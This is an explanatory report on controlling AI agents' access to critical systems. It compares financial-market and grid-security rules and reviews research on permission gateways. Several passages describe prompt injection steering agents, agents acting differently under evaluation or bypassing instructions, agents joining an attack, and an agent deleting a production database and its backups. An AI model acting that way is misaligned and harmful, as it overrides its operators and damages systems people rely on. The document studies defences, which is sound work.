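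| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic rejection of erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks in the systems that fed the router, but too few on the orders that left it |
| Automatic rejection of orders above a capital limit for the whole firm | Limits for some trading groups that ignored outstanding orders, and no automatic stop linked to a firm-wide limit |
| Controls and procedures to manage the risks of access | No second check when staff installed router code, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
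| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document that left out one trading desk until July 2012 |
| A yearly review and a certificate of compliance | Reviews that did not consider a router malfunction, and a certificate that mentioned only "processes" to comply |

Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. On 1 August the high trading volume also delayed its reports.

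The speed of the accident shows why the SEC wanted automatic rejection. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second if they grew steadily. The account holding them had a $2 million limit but no automatic stop. At that rate, a stop at the limit would have taken effect in about a second, and one at fifty times the limit in about 40 seconds. Senior staff had noticed the positions growing when the market opened.

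Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The payment was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the prospect of a fine probably added little to Knight's existing incentive to prevent such losses. Before the deadline, its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, mostly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. An inspector who sent excessive orders through the router on a test system would have found that no control blocked them.

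The market access rule did not require officials to approve code in advance, but it still covered how a firm managed the software it connected to the market. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access partly because the firm neither checked how staff installed new code nor retested old code.

The rule's effect on errors is harder to measure. The SEC predicted that price checks would reduce broken trades, which are trades an exchange cancels as mistakes, but it made that prediction before the rule took effect. Knight had not installed the required controls, so its failure is better evidence about compliance than about whether the controls work. A fair test would compare error rates before and after 2011, accounting for changes in trading volume and in the exchanges' own checks.

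### The plan to reach traders' code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, tried to go further. In 2013, after the flash crash and Knight's loss, it published a consultation with more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Reg AT, in December 2015 and published a supplement in November 2016.

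Reg AT would have required firms that trade for themselves by algorithm to register with the CFTC, as Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) explains. Like the SEC's rule, it included checks before each trade, with limits on the size of orders and messages. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures* adds that firms would have had to meet standards for developing, testing and monitoring their trading systems, and to report to exchanges on their risk controls. According to the summary of the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), firms would also have had to disclose their source code without a subpoena.

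Knight's accident is the best argument for such a rule. A check on orders would have limited the damage, but the fault began years earlier with unused code that nobody had retested. Following development and testing standards could have exposed it. The CFTC would also have learned from registration which firms were trading by algorithm, whereas a broker can check orders without the government knowing what its customers run.

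According to the CFTC (2020), critics of the supplement said that it was too prescriptive, could duplicate existing risk controls and had benefits that did not justify its costs. Source code was a separate concern because it contains a firm's trading strategy. The SEC had listed keeping strategies confidential as one of the benefits of direct market access in 2010. Reading the code probably would not have caught Knight's error either, because the new code worked on seven servers and the trouble came from the one that never received it.

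On 25 June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Reg AT and 4–1 to propose a much shorter set of principles, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says discussions with its members and other market participants shaped the replacement. The final version, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), puts three duties on exchanges. Eventus' *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT and Approves Electronic Trading Proposal* (2020) summarises the duties as proposed: safeguards against disruptions from electronic trading, pre-trade controls on electronic orders, and prompt notice to the CFTC of significant disruptions.

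The CFTC therefore ended up regulating the owner of the system that traders connect to. A rule for infrastructure operators would regulate the owner of the system that AI agents connect to, in much the same way. Source code would help an official even less with an AI agent than with a trading algorithm, because it would show the software around the model, but no one can tell from the model's weights how it will respond to a particular email.

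### The European kill function

EU rules cover both the connection and the testing of the algorithm. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It covers controlled deployment, stress tests, material changes and a yearly self-assessment. Britain kept the text after leaving the EU. The version that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm to establish its methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one. The duty on controlled deployment applies to the stage where Knight's technician missed a server.

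Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers this essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly. ESMA doesn't require firms to merge their systems so that one button cancels everything.

A kill function only works on orders that have not yet traded. Knight could not have used one to undo the 4 million trades it had already made, and cancelling outstanding orders would not by itself have stopped the router from sending new ones. Someone also has to decide to use it, and Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect. Emergency shutdown of an AI agent presents the same difficulty.

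### AI agents that trade

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, already has one requirement that covers people as well as market connections. Staff at its member firms who design or significantly modify trading algorithms have to register, as FINRA's *Market Access Rule* notes. Its approach to AI agents is so far much looser. A new section on generative AI in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and work in so many steps that the results are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, record its actions and restrict what it can do, and where a person should be involved.

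These suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA says its existing rules are meant to apply whatever technology a firm uses. It found that its members most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which does not involve placing orders.

Rule 15c3-5 has no exception for AI, so a broker that lets an agent send orders to an exchange must check them like any others. The checks should stop an agent that repeats an order thousands of times or spends beyond its limit. They would do less against prompt injection. An outsider could plant text on a website that persuades an agent to buy shares in a nearly worthless company. If the order is small, reasonably priced and within the customer's credit limit, it looks like any other purchase. Surveillance after the trade might find a pattern, but the customer would already own the shares.

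### From share orders to pumps and breakers

A share order is unusually easy to check because it specifies a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price, which software can compare with the current market in a fraction of a second. A broker can also add up thousands of orders in dollars. Every order to an exchange must pass through a member, and the exchange can halt trading or cancel mistaken trades.

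The chlorine setpoint at the water utility has some of these features. It's a number, so a gateway can refuse a value outside a fixed range. But the correct value depends on the river, and there is no market price to compare it with. The right dose after a storm might be too high on a clear day. To check the dose against conditions, the gateway needs current sensor readings, which may be wrong. A request to open a breaker on the power grid is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what else is connected and how much power is flowing. Work orders and emails are mostly free text, with no number to check.

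Refusing a request is also riskier in a plant than in a market. A trader may lose money if a broker wrongly rejects an order, a problem commenters raised when the SEC proposed its check for duplicate orders. If a gateway wrongly refuses to raise the chlorine dose after a storm, the old setpoint stays in place and the town may receive poorly disinfected water, which cannot be recalled once it reaches the taps. An exchange can stop trading for a while, but a waterworks that shuts down for long leaves the town without supply.

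Brokers automate their checks because an error can cost millions within seconds. The utility's agent might change the setpoint only a few times a day, so the utility could use slower and more thorough checks than a high-speed trader would tolerate, such as spending a minute simulating the effect or asking a member of staff.

Several parts of the SEC's approach transfer more directly. Knight had checks in the systems that fed its router, but the error arose in the router itself. A utility that checked requests only inside the agent's software could make the same mistake, so it should check them again at the last step before the pump's controller. The rule on exclusive control (d) suggests that the company selling the agent should not also control its permission limits. A limit the seller writes into the agent's instructions would be even weaker, because a prompt injection might override it.

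An exchange can add its own controls to a broker's, but the utility owns both the connection and the plant, so its own engineers would have to build any second barrier. The utility also has less to lose directly than Knight did. Knight paid for most of its mistake, while townspeople would bear much of the harm from a dangerous dose. Since Knight neglected its controls even with its own money at risk, regular outside tests would matter more at a waterworks than a yearly certificate from its chief executive.

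## Giving an agent access as if it were a member of staff

Under the market access rule, people need a broker's approval before they can send orders to an exchange. Electricity companies in North America follow a more detailed procedure for staff who use the computers that control the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them. The *PJ Media* writer compared agents with employees in general terms, but NERC's standards allow a stricter, step-by-step comparison.

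### What a person goes through

NERC's *CIP-004-7* is the standard now in force. FERC approved its successor, *CIP-004-8*, in March 2026, and companies must follow it from 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Both versions apply to the grid's more important control systems, not to waterworks. The intervals below are the same in both unless the table names a version.

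| Step | What the company must do for a person | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Confirm the person's identity | Issue the agent its own key and list it in a register |
| Vetting | Check seven years of criminal records, and repeat the assessment at least every seven years | Test the model together with its instructions and tools |
| Training | Train the person before granting access, then at least every 15 months | Write instructions and test the agent on a simulated plant |
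| Authorisation | Grant access based on need | The same |
| Review | Check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation record, and at least every 15 months that each account's privileges are correct and necessary | Compare the register with the accounts in use, automatically and often |
| Removal | Remove remote access and unescorted physical access within 24 hours of a termination; after a transfer, revoke unneeded access by the end of the next calendar day (CIP-004-8) | Cancel the key and stop every running copy |

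The company decides who needs access and sets its own criteria for judging a criminal record. It must also verify that contractors have put their staff through the same checks.

Nuclear plants have a separate rule. Operators of reactors licensed under the older of two sets of licensing rules had to comply with it by 31 March 2010, according to eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. Plants under the newer set must have an access programme running before they first load fuel, according to eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put more emphasis on whether people with unescorted access were trustworthy and reliable, and issued orders to tighten control of their access and monitoring of their movements inside plants, according to NRC's *Access Authorization*.

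Agents can be sorted by whether their access is "unescorted." An agent that suggests a chlorine dose to control-room staff, who enter it themselves, is like a visitor with an escort. An agent that changes the setpoint on its own has unescorted access, and the full set of checks would apply to it.

### An identity of its own

A company gives each employee a separate account so that a log entry can be traced to one person. Many companies have skipped this step with agents. *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that NIST warned in August 2026 about a common shortcut, in which people and companies connect an agent quickly by lending it someone's existing login or a long-lived token. If an agent uses an employee's account to open a database and change a file, the log shows only that the employee's credentials were used, so an investigator can't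 tell what the employee asked for and what the agent chose. NIST recommends giving each agent its own credentials and permissions, linked to whoever authorised it. Microsoft also recommends a separate identity for each agent.

ASD's ACSC and its partners say each agent should be "a distinct principal", a party in its own right, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Typically, the receiving system sends a fresh random number, the agent's software signs it with a private key, and the system checks the signature against a public key on file. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper gets nothing to reuse. The agencies also want a register that ties each identity to an authorised role. They say operators should regularly compare it with the agents that are running and refuse any agent or key missing from it.

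IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in February the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, released a concept paper on governing agents that covers identity and authorisation standards. David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants officials to amend existing rules to spell out what each one means for an agent. The concept paper, the August warning and the allied advice are all guidance, which operators can legally ignore.

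Separate identities work well for agents as they do for people, but it's less obvious what should count as one agent. A person has one account, whereas an agent combines a model, standing instructions and a set of tools, and the operator can run forty copies of that combination at once. If all forty share a key, nobody can tell from the log which copy acted, just as with a shared login. A workable arrangement would be to register the combination once, like a job description, and give each running copy a certificate that expires when the copy stops. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a task, and each of those would need a certificate that names the agent that started it.

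Operators can't register agents they don't know they have. Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a security company, writes that few US federal agencies can produce an inventory of what their agents can reach. He reports that in a May 2026 survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, 24% said they had high or complete visibility into the interfaces through which agents act, while 78% agreed that agents should be managed entities. Netskope sponsored the survey and sells products in this area, so it has a commercial interest in the low visibility figure, but the figure is consistent with NIST's complaint.

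### Background checks and training

A criminal-records check uses someone's past to estimate how they will behave. To the extent that it works, it does so because the person checked is the person who later does the job. A model has no criminal record, so the nearest substitute is to run the agent on a simulated plant, feed it misleading emails and faulty sensor readings, and count how often it requests something dangerous.

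In some respects, an operator can vet an agent more thoroughly than a job applicant, for example by testing it on a thousand versions of the same storm. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They also say that current tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real conditions, and that the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions on different occasions. A good test result is therefore evidence about an agent, but it doesn't establish how the agent will behave once connected to a real plant.

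Test results also go out of date faster than a records check. A check every seven years is tolerable for a control-room engineer because people usually change slowly. A developer can replace the model behind an agent in an evening, and the utility may change the agent's instructions or add a tool the same week. It makes sense to tie approval to a particular version and to test again whenever the model, instructions or tools change. The allied agencies recommend cryptographic attestation, in which software proves that it is running expected and unmodified code. This would catch an unannounced change, but it can't show that the approved version was safe. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the utility needs the developer to supply the proof.

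A rule that requires two parties to agree is weaker when both are copies of the same model, because they may miss the same bad orders. If two people each miss one bad order in 100 and their mistakes are independent, about one bad order in 10,000 will get past both. If two copies miss the same orders, the second check adds nothing and the rate stays at one in 100. Similarly, if fifty utilities use the same model, an email that fools the agent at one may well fool the agents at the others.

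The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that copies of a model don't all behave the same way, as roughly 500 of some 1,200 agents stayed out of it. But their behaviour was far from independent, since hardly any employer would expect more than half its staff to join a break-in. The agents were also exchanging messages, so the figures can't separate a shared tendency in the model from the agents' influence on each other.

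Training also works less well as a control for agents than for staff. NERC's list of training topics includes handling sensitive information and recognising a security incident, so that staff know the rules and can apply them unsupervised. An operator can easily put the same rules into an agent's instructions, but the allied agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives, and a prompt injection may override them. The employees who supervise the agent still need training in how it fails and how to switch it off.

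Many failures involve no bad intent, so a records check would not predict them. IT Brew reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. A person might have made the same mistake, but most people would have asked a colleague about the credentials first.

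### Deterrence and observation

An employee who sabotages a waterworks risks dismissal, a lawsuit and prison. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so penalties have to fall on people and companies: the employee who approved the agent, the utility, and perhaps the firm that supplied it. The threat of penalties can encourage them to set the agent up carefully, but it can't deter the agent during a task.

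Colleagues may also notice that someone has been drinking, has money trouble or has started coming in at odd hours, and such changes usually develop over weeks or months. But a single email can change an agent's behaviour between one request and the next, and there may be no outward sign before the harmful request arrives.

An operator can record far more about an agent than an employer could about a member of staff, including each document it reads and each tool it uses, but the logs are hard to review. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that they are very large and often repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They suggest software that looks for unusual patterns and pauses the agent. At the waterworks, this could be simple for the chlorine setpoint, which the agent has little reason to change more than a few times a day. Spotting an unusual work order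 among hundreds would be much harder.

### Authorisation, review and removal

The administrative steps for staff need fewer changes when applied to an agent. A manager can decide whether an agent needs permission (d), to change the chlorine setpoint, as they would for an engineer, and record the reason.

NERC's intervals are too long for agents, though. A utility could connect an agent to a new tool every week, making about 65 additions in the 15 months before anyone has to check the account's privileges. Kovalsky calls the result "authority drift", in which an agent's access grows beyond what anyone approved. Copies of an agent that run for a few minutes would also start and stop many times between quarterly checks. Software could compare the register with the list of live accounts every hour and report any mismatch to a person.

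An operator can remove an agent's access much faster than a person's. The 24-hour limit makes sense for a dismissed engineer who has handed in a pass and left the building. Knight Capital's accident took only 45 minutes, so a malfunctioning agent should lose its access within seconds. Cancelling a key is quick, provided that the receiving systems check it at every request. The operator also has to find any other agents that the agent started and any passwords it may have read. For the highest-impact systems, CIP-004-8 gives companies 30 days to change shared-account passwords that a departing employee knew. An agent can store or send a password instantly, so a utility should keep shared passwords away from it.

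It's also less clear what should trigger the removal of access. NERC's deadlines start when someone leaves or changes jobs. An agent does neither, so its credential keeps working unless the operator defines its own triggers, such as the end of a task, a new model version or the end of the supplier's contract.

### The Drift tokens

The theft of credentials from Drift shows the harm this can cause. Drift is an AI sales chat agent from Salesloft. Companies used OAuth tokens to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. An OAuth token lets one program use another company's service without the account's password, and anyone with a copy can often use it as easily as the program it was meant for.

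Attackers stole Drift's tokens in August 2025 and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky. They then searched the data for more credentials. The tokens carried the same broad access that Drift used for its own work, and companies had rarely reviewed that access after granting it. The FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory in September.

Nothing in Kovalsky's account suggests that Drift's AI misbehaved. Thieves could have done the same with the tokens of an ordinary program, so the case is evidence about standing credentials more than about agents. It also shows the limits of a staff-style procedure. No employee had left, so NERC's 24-hour deadline would not have applied. A quarterly check would have found that each customer had authorised Drift. A review of privileges might have reduced the access, if it had come in time and the reviewer had asked what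 Drift needed.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, with a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged request. An attacker who copies a ten-minute token can use it for at most ten minutes. Short lifetimes help less if the attacker controls the system that requests new tokens, because that system will keep getting them.

A supplier might use AI agents to control chlorine dosing at several hundred waterworks and keep a permanent key to each one's setpoint. A single theft of those keys would expose every plant, much as the theft from Drift exposed its customers. Each utility would be safer if it issued the key itself, limited it to its own plant and could cancel it without asking the supplier.

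### Remote access by a "person"

NERC has a separate standard for connections from outside, and its wording creates a gap for agents. The standard requires companies to put control systems inside an electronic security perimeter, a boundary that network traffic can cross only at controlled points. It also sets extra requirements for "interactive remote access", which Texas RE (2024), one of the regional bodies that oversee grid companies, summarises for the current version, CIP-005-7. Users must connect through an intermediate system, so their own computers never connect directly to the control system. The company must encrypt the session and require multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a device.

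NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives the current definition of interactive remote access and a revised one, which FERC approved in March 2026. Both cover user-initiated access "by a person" and exclude communication between systems. The revision removed several phrases about the software and computers involved but kept "by a person". Neither definition mentions AI agents.

How the definition applies depends on how the agent works:

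- An engineer at home logs in and changes a setting. This is interactive remote access, with all the extra requirements.
- An email from a supplier starts the agent at three in the morning, and it connects to the control system. No person initiated the access, so on a plain reading it is system-to-system communication and the requirements don't apply.
- An engineer asks the agent to "keep the dose right overnight", and it connects six times. A person started the task but not the individual connections, and the text doesn't settle which matters.
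- An engineer logs in properly and then lets an agent work the screen. The engineer has met the requirements, but the agent does the rest under the engineer's name.
- The agent runs on a computer inside the perimeter. Both definitions exclude access that starts there, even by a person.

Auditors can't identify the software at the other end of a connection, so they look at the communication protocol, according to *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019) from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body. They treat it as a problem if the firewall accepts traffic from anywhere other than an intermediate system over a protocol that a person could use interactively. Under this test, an agent that operates a remote desktop would probably get the extra controls, while the same agent changing the same setting over a data connection would not.

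FERC was worried about automated connections long before AI agents. It warned that where the controls on interactive access don't apply, a machine could reach a control system without credentials, encryption or an intermediate system (quoted by the grid security blogger Alrich, 2016). The response was a vendor rule in CIP-005-7, which requires companies to be able to see and disable vendors' active remote sessions, whether a person or a system is connecting (Texas RE slides, 2022). The rule therefore covers an agent that a supplier runs from its own offices, but not one that the electricity company runs itself, although both may have the same access.

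Some general protections would still apply to the company's own agent. Under NERC's *CIP-005-8*, the successor to the current version, a company must allow only needed traffic through the perimeter and document the reason for allowing it. It must also have a way to detect malicious traffic at its most important sites. These requirements would limit where the agent can connect, but they wouldn't identify the agent or check each of its requests.

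Adding "or an AI agent" to the definition would be easy, but multi-factor authentication would then need a different meaning. It usually relies on something a person knows, has or is. An agent has no fingerprint, and if its password and second code are stored on the same server, an intruder can steal both at once. A key in tamper-resistant hardware, a short-lived certificate and proof that the agent's code is unmodified would come closer to serving the purpose of multi-factor authentication. Intermediate systems are easier to adapt to agents, because a gateway can do the same job. CIP-005-8 forbids intermediate systems from sharing processors or memory with the control systems they protect, and a gateway for agents should follow the same rule.

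Any such requirement will also need rules on exceptions. The new standards use the phrase "per system capability" to let a company skip some controls that its equipment can't perform, if it finds an equally effective alternative. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) objects that companies could grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone, and orders NERC to set criteria and require reports. Without similar rules for agents, a utility might decide that its supplier's product couldn't support a control and keep no record of the decision.

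According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the new personnel standard covers people who administer computers that host grid-control software alongside other programs, because they can affect that software without logging in to it. People who can change an agent's model, instructions or tools are in a similar position, and NERC could also require the same vetting and training for them. It could not require vetting for everyone who can influence the agent, since that includes any stranger whose email the agent reads.

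### Borrowed authority or its own

A stricter position is that an agent should hold no authority of its own and use only the rights that a particular person lends it for a particular request. Hardy's capabilities work this way, since the customer lends the compiler access to one file. Under such a scheme, the agencies' hypothetical patching agent could not have deleted the firewall logs, because the insider who asked had no right to delete them. There would be no permanent key to steal, and dismissing an employee would end the agent's ability to act for them.

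One objection to lending an agent an employee's rights is that much of the agent's value lies in work that nobody asks for at the time. If a storm hits at night and the agent is supposed to raise the chlorine dose, there may be no one there to lend it the right. Another objection is that employees often have far more access than a task needs. A plant manager who asks for a summary of suppliers' emails would be lending the agent all of a manager's rights, including the right to change the setpoint. And if the agent gets those rights by logging in as the manager, the log again can't show which of them did what.

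NIST's proposal lies between the two positions. The agent has its own identity and permissions, but they can be traced to whoever authorised it. When a person makes a request, the system can check the permissions of both the person and the agent, and allow only what both may do. For example, if the waterworks agent holds all five permissions but a maintenance planner may only read the sensor history (a) and create work orders (c), the agent can use only those two permissions when handling the planner's requests.

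This protects against the planner but only partly against outsiders. If a control-room engineer who is allowed to change the setpoint makes the request, both the engineer and the agent hold permission (d), so an instruction hidden in a supplier's email could still make the agent change the setpoint. Passing on only the rights each request needs, as Hardy's scheme does, would prevent this whenever the request has nothing to do with chlorine.

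For unattended work, the utility must give the agent some authority in advance. It can keep that authority narrow, let it expire unless someone renews it, and make a named employee responsible for it. The same controls should apply when one agent passes work to another. ASD's ACSC and its partners want every such delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, so that an investigator can trace a change at the pump back through each agent to the person who first allowed it.

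## Setting the size of a permission

A traceable identity lets the utility find out which agent sent a request and who authorised it, but doesn't limit what the agent may request. Permission (d), the right to change the chlorine setpoint, could cover any value at any hour or only small changes during one storm, and an access list might show both as "write to setpoint".

### Bounds on a single permission

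Engineers can limit a permission in at least six ways. The values below are invented for a waterworks that normally aims for 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L) of treated water.

| Bound | What it limits | A version for permission (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the agent may read, recommend or act, and how | Change the target, but not the alarm settings or the pump's speed |
| Resource | Which object the agent may act on | The chlorine setpoint at one treatment works |
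| Value range | Which values it may enter | 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L |
| Rate of change | How fast it may move the value | No more than 0.3 mg/L within any hour |
| Duration | When the permission ends | 6 a.m. tomorrow |
| Task | What the permission is for | Tonight's storm, a task that a named engineer opened |

The law gives a starting point for the range, but not a good limit for a single request. US federal rules cap chlorine in drinking water at 4 mg/L as a yearly average, so one night at 6 mg/L might not break them. They also allow river water to enter the pipes with less than 0.2 mg/L for up to four hours. The utility therefore needs a tighter range of its own. When an engineer creates the permission, software can still reject a range that extends beyond the legal figures, such as one where the engineer typed 20 instead of 2.0.

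The rate limit gives staff time to notice a mistake. Starting from 1.2 mg/L, the agent would need more than two hours to reach 2.0 mg/L, the top of its range. The limit has to apply to the total change over an hour. Otherwise, the agent could make the same change in a minute with eight requests of 0.1 mg/L. The limit need not slow staff down, since they can correct the target directly.

Read permissions need limits too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much data a tool returns and removing sensitive fields. For permission (b), the utility could show the agent only emails from suppliers with open orders, which would also keep it from reading most text written by strangers.

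### How a gateway decides a request

A request should succeed only if the agent, the person it acts for, the task and the current conditions all allow it. In set notation:

effective permission = agent's limits ∩ person's rights ∩ task's limits ∩ current conditions

Suppose the agent's role allows targets from 0.5 to 2.5 mg/L, the engineer who opened the storm task may set 0.4 to 3.5, and the task allows 0.8 to 2.0. The overlap is 0.8 to 2.0. In the past hour the target has risen from 1.3 to 1.5. To stay within 0.3 of every target from that hour, the next one must lie between 1.2 and 1.6. If the agent now requests 1.8, the gateway goes through these steps:

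1. It verifies the agent's credential and finds the task and the engineer linked to it.
2. It confirms that the task covers this action on this setpoint and is still open.
3. It checks that the chlorine sensor is working. If not, the current conditions allow no change at all.
4. It compares 1.8 with the allowed values, 1.2 to 1.6, and refuses.
5. It logs the request and the reason, and returns the reason to the agent.

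The agent could then request 1.6, which the gateway would accept. The gateway should also alert the control room to the refusal, because the storm may require 1.8.

When a permission expires, the changes the agent made with it remain. After 6 a.m. the agent can no longer change the target, but the last value it entered stays in place. The gateway could restore 1.2 mg/L automatically or ask staff to confirm the current value. After a storm, asking staff is probably safer because the river may still be dirty.

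### What a gateway depends on

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) groups recent research into four types of mechanism, and gateways belong to the third. The examples are from the fictional waterworks.

| Family | What it does | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | Turns a task or an organisation's rules into limits | Rules that match what people meant, and trustworthy source material | The limits on the storm task |
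| Identity and delegation | Ties each request to an agent and a person, and limits what agents pass on | Correct checking of credentials, and agreement on what each grant means | A certificate that names the engineer |
| Checking actions | Allows or refuses each operation | Every route passing through the check, and accurate descriptions of what each tool does | The gateway in front of the setpoint |
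| Controlling information | Tracks where data came from, what it may influence and who may receive it | Accurate labels and sound rules for exceptions | A rule that a supplier's email can't influence the target |

The survey reports no measurements of its own, but it explains how a system can fail even when each part works correctly. In one example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this accurately, but the software issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential properly and would accept a message to anyone. The same thing would happen at the waterworks if an engineer approved a range of 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L but the control system received only "may write to setpoint". The last check before the controller has to include the range, and the control system must refuse the agent's credential if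 it arrives by a route that bypasses that check.

A limit can also fail when several agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Together they buy two, though neither exceeds its own limit. Two copies of the dosing agent, each allowed to change the setpoint by 0.3 mg/L an hour, could move it by 0.6 mg/L in an hour. The gateway needs one shared allowance for the setpoint, and has to deduct each change before carrying it out so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remainder.

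### Does a narrow permission prevent harm?

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolated the effect of permissions by holding the agent's behaviour fixed. Five small language models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with instructions planted in the material they read. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request once, then submitted it unchanged to services that differed only in how they authorised it. With a broad credential, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model, but it carried out none when credentials were limited to the task's actions and resources.

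The models were as easy to fool as before. Together, the five models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. The broad credential let 1,649 of those actions through, and some of the rest failed for other reasons. Two further protections, a proof that the sender held the right key and a separate policy program, stopped no additional harmful actions because the narrow scope had already stopped them all.

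Zero is roughly what you would expect from a correct check with the right limits. Hagverdiyev supplied the limits for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a busy organisation would choose them well. Hagverdiyev also didn't verify that the models finished their work. After a refusal, the models took another safe step or stopped safely in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending mostly on the model.

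### Deriving permissions from the task

An engineer can write an agent's limits for storms by hand because storms recur. An office agent might get hundreds of different requests in a week, so researchers have tried to derive its permissions automatically.

*Progent* (2025) describes a gateway that restricts an agent's use of tools. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, including numerical limits. Ordinary software enforces the rules and refuses any action that none of them allows. The model can propose changes as the agent works, and another program checks whether the new rules permit only a subset of what the old ones did. If so, the change takes effect at once. Any wider set of rules needs approval.

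On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed about as many of its proper tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically accepted every change that widened the rules. Only 6% of proposed changes widened them, so a careful user would have had few to review, and with human review no attack succeeded. But the design relies on the original request being honest, and it can't stop an attack that stays within what the task needs. A planted email could still lead the dosing agent to choose 2.0 mg/L on a calm night if the permitted range included 2.0.

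Limiting permissions caused more task failures in other systems. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, had two models predict which of 15 permissions each task needed, using 100 test tasks at an invented company. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. A much smaller model that Noyan trained for the job left out a needed permission in 21% and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must leave out a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a set level of precision. None of the settings met both conditions.

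*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compares its own system, SEAgent, with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps applications apart. IsolateGPT's accuracy fell by more than 20% on tasks that needed several tools, while SEAgent did about as well as an unprotected agent. The performance loss therefore varies widely between designs, and the designs' own developers reported the smallest losses.

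Training can also reduce the number of requests a gateway has to refuse. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use only the authority each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and events in which the model exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. That rate would still be high enough to justify a gateway for a chlorine setpoint.

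All of these systems depend on the plan the agent chooses for the task. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need each of its permissions, even though the task could be done without them. Similarly, the dosing agent might calculate a target on site from the sensor history, or it might send the history to a forecasting company, which would require permission (e), to send messages outside the utility. If the agent chose the forecasting company, a system that only removes permissions the plan doesn't need would still grant (e).

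### Eight months in a cloud provider's network

The fullest account of such controls in live infrastructure is *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose six authors all work at Microsoft, describes a system that controls what more than 20 AI agents can do in the network of a large cloud provider with hundreds of data centres. Each request must pass five layers, any of which can block it.

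| Layer | Example in the paper | Equivalent at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Membership of a security group | An entry in the utility's register of agents |
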